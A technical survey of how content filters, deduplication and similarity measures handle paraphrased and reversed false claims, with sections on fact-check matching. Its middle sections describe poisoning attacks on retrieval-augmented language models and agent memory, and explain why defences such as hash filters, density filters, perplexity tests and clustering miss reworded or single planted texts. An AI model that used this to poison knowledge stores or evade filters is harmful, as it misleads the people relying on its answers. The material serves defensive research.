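# Robustness of content filters and trust decisions to paraphrased false claims

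## What filters and trust checks compare, and what a paraphrase changes

A content filter is a program that reads a text and decides whether to let it into a system, such as a social network, a search index, a company's knowledge base, or the notes an AI assistant keeps about its user. A trust decision sets how much weight to give a text that is already in the system. Operators use both against false claims, and both usually work by measuring how closely a text matches reference material, such as a list of claims that fact-checkers have rejected. But anyone can reword a false claim, and a language model can produce a thousand versions for very little money, so a comparison built around one wording may miss another.

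A paraphrase makes the same claim in different words, while a reversal keeps most of the words but makes the opposite claim. For example, the invented false claim "The new vaccine causes infertility in young women" can be paraphrased as "Young women who take the new vaccine can no longer have children" and reversed as "The new vaccine does not cause infertility in young women." A good check would treat the claim and its paraphrase alike and the reversal differently. Checks that use little computation tend to group the claim with its reversal and treat the paraphrase differently.

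### Blocking, linking and believing

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes systems that match an upload against known items from systems that predict a category for new content. It also distinguishes hard consequences, such as removal, from soft ones, such as a flag or a lower ranking. For false claims, it helps to classify systems by purpose instead, because operators use the same similarity score for three different decisions.

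Blocking refuses or deletes a text. Linking connects a text to an item someone has already judged, such as an existing fact-check, an earlier copy or a stored answer, and then applies whatever is attached to that item to the new text. Believing means deciding how far to rely on a claim, based on evidence, the number of sources that report it, or its provenance (the record of which source or channel the text came from).

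Blocking the vaccine reversal by mistake removes a correct denial. Linking it to the fact-check of the original claim labels a true sentence "false", which is arguably worse. Belief also depends on linking. A program that counts sources has to link copies first, since ten reprints of one report are one source, and it counts every copy it fails to link as an independent confirmation. Only provenance does not depend on wording, though it has other weaknesses.

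### Hashes and keyword lists

The simplest comparison is exact matching. The program runs a known text through a hash function, which returns a short code, and stores the code in a table. It then hashes each new text and looks for its code in the table. This is fast even with an enormous table, and two different texts almost never share a code. But as Gorwa and colleagues explain, a cryptographic hash changes completely with any change in the input, even the colour of one pixel in a picture. Adding a comma to a text has the same effect. Programs can remove punctuation and convert capitals to lower case before hashing, but replacing a word with a synonym still changes the code. The three vaccine sentences have unrelated codes.

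Perceptual hashes get around this problem for pictures and video. They record features such as shapes or sound frequencies, so a cropped or watermarked copy still has a similar code. After a gunman livestreamed the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook stored hashes of about 800 versions of the video. By the company's count, people tried to upload it about 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and automatic systems stopped about 1.2 million of those attempts. This worked as well as it did because an altered copy of a video still consists mostly of the same images, whereas a paraphrase can keep none of the original's wording.

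Keyword filters look for listed words or patterns anywhere in a text. A rule that requires both "vaccine" and "infertility" catches the claim and its reversal but misses the paraphrase, which never uses the word "infertility". A rule that requires only "vaccine" catches all three, but it also catches clinics' vaccine appointment reminders. Gorwa and colleagues describe both failures in practice: users work out which words are listed and avoid them, and the list blocks innocent texts in which a banned word is harmless or part of a longer word. Patterns that allow for spelling variants catch only the variants someone anticipated.

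### Counting shared word sequences

A more forgiving method measures how much two texts overlap. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out the version still in use. Cut each text into all its runs of *w* consecutive words, called shingles, and treat the result as a set. The resemblance of texts A and B, now usually called their Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in either:

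J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With two-word sequences, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, the vaccine sentences come apart as follows. Italics mark what a sentence shares with the claim.

| Text | Two-word sequences | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the new, new vaccine, vaccine causes, causes infertility, infertility in, in young, young women | 7 |
| Paraphrase | *young women*, women who, who take, take the, *the new*, *new vaccine*, vaccine can, can no, no longer, longer have, have children | 11 |
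| Reversal | *the new*, *new vaccine*, vaccine does, does not, not cause, cause infertility, *infertility in*, *in young*, *young women* | 9 |

The claim and the paraphrase share 3 sequences. Together they contain 7 + 11 − 3 = 15 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 3/15, or 0.20. The claim and the reversal share 5 of 7 + 9 − 5 = 11 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45. By this measure, the reversal is more than twice as similar to the claim as the paraphrase is. Any threshold low enough to link the paraphrase to the claim also links the reversal, and a threshold between the two scores links only the reversal.

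Changing the length of the sequences does not help. Single words give 0.33 for the paraphrase and 0.64 for the reversal, and three-word sequences give 0.07 and 0.27. At five words both scores are zero, because hardly any five-word sequences survive an edit in sentences this short. Broder noted that one changed word alters up to *w* sequences, so scores based on long sequences fall too much after small edits, while scores based on short ones do not reflect word order. The example is not contrived, because people reverse a sentence by inserting or swapping a word or two and restate it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits similarity checks in agent software using sentence pairs built for the purpose. In those pairs, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full rewrites had about 0.06.

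Comparing every pair this way is too slow for a large collection, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity faster. It uses a hash function to give every word sequence a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that the two texts' smallest numbers match equals their Jaccard similarity. The claim and the paraphrase contain 15 distinct sequences between them, each equally likely to have the lowest number. If the lowest number belongs to one of the 3 shared sequences, it is the smallest for both texts. Otherwise, only one text contains that sequence, and their smallest numbers differ. The probability of a match is therefore 3/15. The fraction of matches over *k* hash functions estimates the Jaccard similarity *J* with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k).

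*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which documents a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, describes a typical current pipeline. It keeps 64 numbers per document, so the standard error of the similarity estimate is never above about 0.06. To avoid comparing all pairs, it splits the 64 numbers into 16 bands of 4 and considers only pairs that match on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity *s* passes this step with probability 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶. That is close to certain at 0.8, about 64% at 0.5, and under 3% at 0.20, the similarity of the vaccine paraphrase. The pipeline then computes the exact similarity of the remaining pairs and treats those at 0.80 or above as duplicates, a step that removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents. This is an excellent way to remove near-copies, but MinHash is only a faster way to estimate Jaccard similarity, so it has the same weaknesses.

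### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To link texts that share no words, a program needs some representation of what they are about. An embedding model provides one by turning each text into a fixed-length list of numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three open models from Alibaba that produce 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers per text. Each training example contains a query, a text that matches it and several that do not. Each step adjusts the model so that the matching text scores higher against the query than the others do. After many millions of examples, texts on related matters get similar lists of numbers even when their vocabulary differs.

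The usual score is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

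The operator still has to choose the cosine similarity above which the system treats two texts as the same. Frias collected the default thresholds in common software. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a filter that drops a document as redundant at 0.95. An evaluator in LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit, accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. Redundancy and correctness are different questions, but the two tools use the same cosine measure for both and change only the threshold.

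The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated, 0 to 0.2 on a scale up to 1. Most models gave these pairs a cosine between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family of models gave them between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 is strict for most models and rather loose for that family, so a threshold copied from another system is close to arbitrary.

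The human ratings of relatedness behind the standard similarity benchmark mostly follow topic, as Cao points out, and a claim and its denial have the same topic. In Cao's opening example, a headline about polar bears and obesity, eight of nine models placed the negated headline closer to the original than they placed a paraphrase, and the ninth had a tie. Embeddings correct much of word overlap's failure to recognize paraphrases, but it is doubtful that they correct its failure to detect reversed meaning.

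### Models that take both texts at once

An embedding compresses each text into a list of numbers before the texts are compared, so the comparison cannot recover any detail the numbers leave out. A cross-encoder instead takes both texts as a single input and returns one score. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) explain in *Sentence-BERT* that this lets the model relate the words of one text directly to the words of the other, so it can compare "causes" with "does not cause" before any information is lost.

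They also report that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs of a cross-encoder, or about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. Embedding the sentences takes 10,000 runs, or about 5 seconds, and comparing the embeddings by cosine takes another hundredth of a second. The usual compromise is to fetch a few dozen candidates with an embedding search, then reorder them with a reranker, a cross-encoder trained for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues build their reranker from a language model. They put both texts into one prompt and compute the score by comparing the model's probability of answering "yes, this is relevant" with its probability of answering "no".

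Rerankers are limited as a way to judge false claims because their scores normally measure relevance, and a text that denies a claim is highly relevant to it. Some rerankers also lack a usable cut-off score. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026), a study of systems that reuse stored answers, contrasts rerankers trained on yes-or-no labels with those trained only to rank candidates. A ranking-only score can identify the best of ten candidates but does not show whether that candidate is good enough.

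An entailment model is built the same way but has different outputs. Given two texts, it labels the pair as entailment (if the first is true, so is the second), contradiction or neutral. One widely used training set holds 570,000 sentence pairs with these labels. On the vaccine sentences, a model that works properly returns entailment for the paraphrase and contradiction for the reversal. Of the comparisons described so far, only this one has a separate output for the opposite of a claim. "The vaccine made 40 women in Leeds infertile" entails that it made some women infertile, but the second claim does not entail the first, so a program that checks whether two texts mean the same thing has to test entailment in both directions.

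A general language model can compare claims by following a written instruction. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, had one rate pairs of claims from 0 to 4. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

Reading both texts together does not always give a better result than comparing separate embeddings. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compared the two designs, built on the same base models, on German and English test items. With one small base model, the embedding version did substantially better in both languages. With the others, the results varied by model and language.

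### Two demands and one threshold

Any check on claims should ignore changes of wording but detect changes of meaning. Word-based scores fail at both, as an example from Makaiová and colleagues shows. For the sentence "The cat sat on a mat," such scores typically rank "The mat sat on a cat" as a closer match than "My cat sat on a rug."

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. Lowering it links more paraphrases, but also more reversals and more texts that merely share a topic, while raising it removes the paraphrases along with the false links. If reversals score higher than paraphrases, as in the vaccine example, no threshold can accept the paraphrases and reject the reversals, so the system has to compare texts in a different way.

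Two measures describe where a system sits on this scale: recall, the share of bad items it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of good items it wrongly flags. Neither is enough alone to judge a system, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. A fair comparison holds one measure fixed and reports the other.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how well detectors link copies of news articles to their originals. Their word-sequence detector, with five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.6, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. To compare several detectors fairly, they then set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of a comparison set of other articles. The looser threshold barely helped the word-sequence detector, whose recall on the rewrites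 was 0.06, compared with 0.75 for the best embedding model, 0.36 for a cross-encoder and 0.27 for a reranker. The comparison set was chosen automatically and was noisy, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.75 is too wide for that to explain.

When false claims are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its recall and false positive rate look good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts repeat a false claim, and a filter has a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It catches 75 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about seven in eight flags are wrong. That may be acceptable if fact-checkers review every flag, but not if the filter deletes posts automatically.

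### Stores that a language model reads from

Many of these comparisons now run inside systems where the reader is a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model answers from documents fetched for the question. The operator splits the documents into passages and stores each one with its embedding. The system then embeds the question, fetches the few passages with the highest cosine similarity, sometimes reorders them with a reranker, and places them in the prompt. None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. A question about the vaccine and fertility could well fetch the claim, the paraphrase and the reversal together, since all three are on the topic. Placing false text where such a search will fetch it is called poisoning. If a poisoner rewords one claim five times, the system may fetch only versions of that claim.

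An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, and its memory is a store that it writes to in one session and reads from in later ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns conversations, tool results and the agent's own reasoning into notes, and generally extracts what looks useful instead of keeping the exchange word for word. Evolution merges notes, settles conflicts between them and discards some. Retrieval brings back the relevant notes when the agent next has to act. Unlike a retrieval system, which keeps documents as they were written, a memory system rewords what it takes in, so a check built around the original text may no longer match the note. Errors also last longer. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop in which the agent's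 decisions shape what it writes and the notes shape its next decisions, and warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

For such systems, researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. This rate can't be inferred from the filter's recall alone. A poisoned passage that gets past the filter may never come up in a search, or the model may disregard it, and then the attack fails. Repeated attempts, however, improve the attacker's chances. If a filter caught each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, at least one of five attempts would still get through 41% of the time. Rewording is a bigger problem than this calculation suggests, because the attempts are not independent. Most of these filters give the same result for the same text every time, so an attacker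 who finds one wording that passes can keep using it until somebody changes the filter.

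## Removing duplicate texts from a poisoned knowledge base

An operator who suspects that a knowledge base is poisoned can start by deleting duplicate texts, since a planted claim does more damage when several texts repeat it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest form of this defence in *PoisonedRAG*, and it had no effect.

The experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public sets: Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches; HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one text; and MS MARCO, which collects Bing searches. Each question was assigned a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and five texts supporting each wrong answer were added to a knowledge base of between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts. The system answers from the five texts that score as the best matches for the question,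 so the planted texts can fill all five places. On Natural Questions, they filled 96% of the places, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

A language model had written the five texts separately, so some could have been identical. Zou and colleagues therefore computed a SHA-256 hash of every text in the knowledge base and removed texts with the same hash. This filter changed neither the share of poisoned texts among those fetched nor the attack success rate, which stayed at 0.97 on Natural Questions, 0.99 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MS MARCO.

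Part of each planted text echoes the question, which helps the search find it, and that part can be the same in all five. The rest supports the false answer in prose generated separately for each text, so the five texts have different hashes and a filter that compares hashes doesn't remove them.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, later tested a hash filter against the same attack and counted correct answers. Without a defence, the system answered no questions correctly. With the filter, it answered 13% correctly on Natural Questions, 17% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO. The system was still useless, since it failed on about four questions in five, but even this small gain is hard to reconcile with the earlier result.

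### Matching words by meaning

One repair is to stop looking for copies and examine each fetched text for signs of manipulation. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that the PoisonedRAG texts are unusually full of words from the question and from the attacker's answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, measures this. A small language model reads the question together with one fetched text and gives a provisional answer. The filter then looks in the text for words that match the question or that answer, and computes

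density = occurrences of matching words ÷ number of different words in the text

The filter discards any text with a density of 0.2 or more, where density is the number of times matching words occur divided by the number of different words in the text. For example, if a text has 60 different words and matching words occur 15 times, its density is 15/60, or 0.25, and the filter discards it. But if 5 of those 15 are synonyms and the filter counts only exact matches, the density falls to 10/60, or 0.17, and the filter keeps the text.

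To recognize synonyms, FilterRAG compares the embeddings of individual words and treats two words as matching if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. Edemacu and colleagues varied that threshold on MS MARCO, with GPT-4 writing the answers:

| Word-similarity threshold | Poisoned share of texts passed to GPT-4 | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (exact matches only) | 41.5% | 26.0% | 62.1% |
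| 0.9 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 83.1% |
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 83.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 76.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 49.7% |

With no filter, the attack succeeded 82% of the time and GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly. With a clean knowledge base, the figures were 5% and 85%. Nearly all of the improvement from matching by meaning came from lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9, and lowering it further to 0.6 added little more than one percentage point of accuracy. Below 0.6, so many words counted as matches that the filter began to discard unpoisoned texts. At 0.4, the filter removed every poisoned text, but GPT-4 answered only half the questions correctly because the filter had also removed the evidence it needed.

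The results are just as sensitive to the density cut-off. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts accuracy from 84% to 62%, and raising it to 0.3 more than doubles the attack success rate, to 20%. Edemacu and colleagues also trained a classifier that combines the density with other statistics. It did slightly better than the fixed cut-off, with a 6% attack success rate and 85% accuracy at a word-similarity threshold of 0.6. Both versions have to run the small model once for every fetched text.

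The test was rather artificial. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for exactly two of the four fetched texts to be poisoned, and they tested only the PoisonedRAG attack, whose texts had given them the idea for the density measure. A short, honest text that answers the question directly can also have a high density. A long document with one false statement among many true ones should have a low density, so I expect it would pass.

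### Similarity to the question and predictability

RAGuard, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, adds a test of how natural the text is. It fetches 15 texts instead of 5, to give honest texts a better chance of appearing, then splits each text in half and computes the perplexity of each half. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, and it is high for garbled text. RAGuard removes a text if either half has unusually high perplexity or if the two halves differ unusually. It also removes texts that are suspiciously similar to the question. A value counts as unusual if it is past the cutoff for the most extreme 2.5% of values in a random sample of 1,000 texts from the knowledge base.

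The similarity test compares each text only with the question, not with the other texts, so it does not detect when several texts paraphrase the same claim. Used alone against PoisonedRAG, it missed 30.5% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, 50.2% on HotpotQA and 79.8% on MS MARCO. A likely reason is that honest answers also resemble the question, and a planted text only has to score slightly higher than they do. On the same datasets, the perplexity tests alone missed 10.7%, 29.5% and 35.0%, and the whole system missed 3.8%, 5.9% and 7.6%.

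However, those figures are not fully consistent. RAGuard removes a text if any test flags it. On MS MARCO the perplexity tests caught 65.0% of the poisoned texts and the similarity test caught 20.2%, so the whole system could catch at most 85.2%, yet Cheng and colleagues report 92.4%. The system must also wrongly flag at least as many honest texts as any one of its tests, but they report 3.9% for the system and 13.5% for the similarity test. The random sample makes the thresholds vary from run to run, though probably not by enough to explain these discrepancies.

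Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned texts to make them look more like legitimate ones. RAGuard then missed 4.8% of them on Natural Questions, 6.2% on HotpotQA and 6.7% on MS MARCO, about as many as before paraphrasing. It missed 0.8% to 2.3% of the texts that people rewrote by hand. At least 97% of the answers were correct in every case. This looks like a good result, but it is not clear which test caught the rewritten texts. Fluent paraphrases should weaken the perplexity tests, and the similarity test performed poorly even on the original texts.

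### Comparing the planted texts with one another

A duplicate filter can also compare whole texts by their embeddings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, tested one that treats two texts as duplicates if their cosine similarity is 0.8 or more, and keeps only the first. It reduced the success of PoisonedRAG by 19.2%, more than the hash filter did, but reduced the success of their own attack, whose texts vary more, by only 6.5%.

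Li and colleagues applied this filter only to the poisoned texts. A real operator does not know which texts are poisoned and would have to compare all of them, including legitimate texts that are similar because they cover the same subject. At this threshold, Li and colleagues found that 63% of the pairs among PoisonedRAG's texts were duplicates, compared with 33% for their own attack and 16% for natural texts. The filter could therefore delete many legitimate texts if applied to a whole knowledge base.

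Even when it works perfectly, removing duplicates also leaves one copy of the false claim behind. That would still help a defence such as RobustRAG, which answers from each text separately and then combines the answers. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded against RobustRAG 97% of the time when all five fetched texts were poisoned, but 13% of the time when only one was. However, a cosine threshold of 0.8 does not reliably reduce five paraphrases to one.

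In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and remove the whole group. Texts written to support one false answer tend to be closer together than honest texts on the same question. In 896 of the 900 cases they examined, the poisoned texts were closer to one another than to the honest ones.

GuardRAG fetches ten texts and first drops near-copies, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more. It then finds the distance from each remaining text to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the widest gap. If they are 0.30, 0.30, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, the widest gap runs from 0.36 to 0.60, and its midpoint, 0.48, becomes the threshold for grouping texts into clusters. An upper limit on the threshold stops the system from grouping texts that are merely on the same topic. Each cluster of at least three texts gets a score:

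suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of texts + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's centre

GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score and passes the rest to the language model. Against the PoisonedRAG texts, it removed every poisoned text on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% on MS MARCO. The attack success rates on these datasets, averaged over six language models, were 0.8%, 4.0% and 8.0% respectively. GuardRAG also removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the honest texts. Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG, an earlier defence that also uses clustering, against the same attack and found that it removed far more of the honest texts, between 55% and 69%.

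If an attacker plants only one or two texts, GuardRAG cannot remove them because they are too few to form a cluster. Five near-copies could also escape, because the first step reduces them to one text, which the clustering step then leaves alone. Accurate texts that closely agree, such as reworded versions of one correct news report, can look like a coordinated attack. Jiao and colleagues report that answers remain good when the knowledge base is clean, but agreement between texts is weak evidence that they are false.

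### Rewording the question or the documents

Paraphrasing can also be a defence. The system rewrites the user's question before searching, or the documents before the language model reads them, to try to disrupt something the attack depends on. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks that plant a single document, describes rewriting the question as an attempt to reduce its word overlap with the planted passage.

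Paraphrasing makes sense as a defense against attacks that depend on an exact string. Some attacks work only when the question contains a secret trigger, such as a particular word, and rewriting the question may remove it. Others rely on a sequence of characters tuned to a particular search model, and rewriting the document can replace that sequence with ordinary words. But a plain false statement doesn't depend on exact wording, so a faithful paraphrase of "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" still names Tim Cook.

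Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times. The attack success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on Natural Questions, from 0.99 to 0.93 on HotpotQA and from 0.91 to 0.79 on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA the search still fetched all the poisoned texts. Zou and colleagues did not reword the documents, because rewriting millions of texts would cost too much. Li and colleagues reworded their poisoned texts before adding them to the knowledge base, and the success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

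In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rewording under conditions harder for the attacker. They planted a single document in a collection of long texts, without knowing what users would ask. In 1,000 trials on biomedical questions, the search retrieved the planted document 75.7% of the time. The table shows how often the system repeated the false claim in those cases, with two older attacks for comparison.

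| Attack | No defence | Question reworded | Documents reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 78.34% | 75.10% | 74.37% |
| PoisonedRAG | 56.32% | 55.01% | 56.18% |
| Strings tuned to a search model | 37.58% | 31.55% | 45.61% |

MIRAGE succeeded in about 59% of all trials without a defence and 56% with either kind of rewording, including trials in which the search missed the document. Rewording the question most affected the attack that uses tuned strings. Rewording the documents made that attack more successful, probably because it turned partly garbled text into readable prose while keeping the false claim.

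MIRAGE also casts some doubt on filters that look for unnatural text. Its poisoned documents had about the same perplexity as unpoisoned ones, and GPT-4o mini recognized only 2.6% of them when asked to pick them out. Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of whole documents, so RAGuard's comparison of two halves might do better. But there is little reason to expect the halves of a fluent document to differ much in predictability.

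Fetching more texts, which RAGuard and GuardRAG both do before filtering, did not help by itself either. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of fetched texts from 5 to 20, the search fetched the planted document in 95.1% of trials instead of 75.7%. When the document was fetched, the system repeated the false claim in 62.78% of cases instead of 78.34%. The two changes cancelled out, and the attack still succeeded in about 60% of all trials. GuardRAG's clustering rule could not be relied on to remove the document, because a single planted text does not make a cluster of three by itself.

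## Matching social media posts to existing fact-checks

Claim matching is the search for an existing fact-check that applies to a new post. Fact-checkers can draw on a list of false claims that somebody has already investigated, which the operator of a poisoned knowledge base doesn't have. Investigations take time and the same claims keep coming back, so a fact-checker who sees a suspicious post first wants to know whether a colleague has already investigated it.

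A post can match a fact-check without paraphrasing the claim that was checked. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) give the example of a German post that mocks people who believe in elections and argues that an "occupier statute" would lapse if turnout fell below 50%. The matching fact-check concerns the claim "Germany is an occupied country", which the post assumes but never states.

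The usual system uses the embedding search and reranker described earlier, with the post as the query and the fact-checks as the collection. Many embedding models accept only a few hundred words of input, so the system splits long fact-checks into paragraphs and compares the post with each one. A person then reads the top results and decides whether any applies to the post.

Working tools often simplify the search. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that searches a database of debunked claims using only the first 100 characters of a text, treated as a headline, and shows results that score above 40. In the German post, those characters contain little besides the joke about the kitchen. The tool also searches by meaning, using a larger part of the text, and only this second search has much chance of finding the right fact-check.

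### Claims that change on their own

Most rewording can happen without an attacker, as when someone translates a claim. In *Lost in translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. Fact-checkers had examined most claims only once, but had examined 10.26% of them (more than 27,000) several times. Of these repeated claims, 32.26% crossed from one language into another. A translation may share no words with the original, so it can defeat a word-based filter as thoroughly as a deliberate paraphrase.

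The wording of a claim also drifts over time. In an earlier preprint, *Lost in Translation* (2023), the same researchers embedded every claim with a model that covers 109 languages and linked any two claims whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. They treated all claims joined by a chain of links as versions of one claim, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three belong together even if A and C have little in common. By following the chains between the least similar versions, they found that claims change gradually, and change more when they move between languages.

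A database that stores only the first version of a claim will match later versions less and less well. Storing each confirmed version next to the original should help, since a new version is likely to be closer to a recent one than to the first.

These counts are rough because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that have already spread widely, and 86 of the 181 organisations the researchers counted work in English. The number of repeats also depends on the embedding model, because a version that the model fails to link to earlier ones is counted as a new claim. Fact-checkers don't record why somebody changed the wording, so the study can't separate evasion from ordinary retelling. Ordinary retelling can produce the same pattern when people translate a claim, change its date or insert a local politician's name.

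### What platforms copy to other posts

A fact-checker can ignore a bad match, but when a platform attaches warnings automatically, users see the mistakes. Platforms have therefore limited matching to near-copies of content that has already been fact-checked.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, still works with independent fact-checkers outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, last updated in April 2025, its software adds a fact-checker's notice to posts that are identical or almost identical to one already fact-checked, and may show those posts to fewer people. It generally does not add the notice to a post that makes a similar claim in different words. Meta says this is because a small change in phrasing can turn a false claim into a true one.

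Under this rule, a notice on the earlier example about the vaccine and infertility would not extend to its paraphrase, which someone would have to rate separately. But the rule also keeps Meta from labeling most correct denials "false". A denial that differs from the original by one word could still count as "almost" the same, and Meta does not specify how similar the two must be.

In the United States, Meta has ended the fact-checking programme and relies on notes that users write. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, explains that a note appears once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If the software detects identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs on those too, and copies it only if enough agree. This approval step makes the system more cautious than the old one. Meta is also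 testing the new system in 16 Latin American countries.

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, began to show notes about an image on other posts with the same image, as Popular Science reported in *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. It then did the same for videos, according to Social Media Today. Neither change helps with a reworded claim posted without an image or video.

Platforms also can't copy a label to matching posts until somebody has labelled the first one. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (September 2026), Indicator looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts per day as its old US fact-checking programme did. Indicator's figures and Meta's claim can both be correct if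 contributors mostly write notes on other posts. For claims that professionals have debunked, though, the lack of a first label is a bigger problem on Instagram than any failure to recognize paraphrases.

### Testing six kinds of edit

How well would a more ambitious matcher cope with reworded posts? Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, took posts with known fact-checks, edited them in ways that fact-checkers see in practice, and measured how much harder the right fact-check became to find. They used six kinds of edit, most of them in a light and a heavy version:

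| Edit | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | normal capitals | everything in capitals |
| Typos, slang and abbreviations | the candidate closest to the original | the candidate furthest from it |
| Negation | one negation | two negations |
| Names of people, places and organisations | at most one replaced | all replaced |
| Rewrite by a language model | the candidate with the fewest changes | the candidate with the most changes |
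| Dialect | African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois | (no separate version) |

A simple program changed the capitalization. For the other edits, GPT-4o received the post and its fact-check and wrote five candidate versions. GPT-4o then checked the candidates under a separate prompt and kept one only if the fact-check still applied, the main claim was the same, and the text read like something a real user might write.

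Three researchers reviewed 60 of the results by hand. Every edit the checker had accepted was valid, but it had accepted only about 56% of the valid edits. The test posts therefore contain valid edits but may leave out some of the more unusual ones, which the checker may have rejected. The 60 results covered only typos, names and dialects, so the review did not assess the negations and rewrites.

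Magomere and colleagues ran 12 search models on two main data sets. CheckThat22 matches tweets with short summaries of fact-checked claims, about 19 words each, and has 202 test tweets and 14,231 fact-checks. FactCheckTweet matches claims with full articles averaging 682 words, and has 537 test claims and 59,951 fact-checks. One of the models was BM25, a standard word-based search. The rest were embedding models, ranging from small ones with around 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to two with 7 billion, which their developers had built from a general language model.

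The measure was mean average precision (MAP), counting only the first 20 places in each post's ranked list. For each correct fact-check in the list, precision is the share of results from the top down to that place that are correct. A post's average precision is the mean of these shares, and MAP is the mean of average precision over all posts. If the correct fact-checks are in 1st and 4th place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If there is only one correct fact-check, in place *r*, the average precision is 1/*r*.

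MAP is very sensitive to how the top results are ranked. If the one correct fact-check slipped from first to second place for every post, MAP would fall from 1 to 0.5, though a fact-checker who reads ten results would hardly notice. A loss of 15 points is serious, but it does not mean that 15% of the correct fact-checks have dropped out of the results a fact-checker would read.

### Why different models fail on different edits

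The table shows the change in MAP on CheckThat22, in percentage points, before any reranking. Each model has its own weak spot.

| Search model | Heavy typos | All capitals | One negation | All names replaced | Heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | −15.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | −0.2 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 (small) | −13.9 | −35.4 | +1.8 | −5.4 | +5.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (small) | −8.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −9.8 | +1.8 |
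| sentence-t5-large (medium) | −5.4 | −9.9 | −27.2 | −5.4 | +1.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

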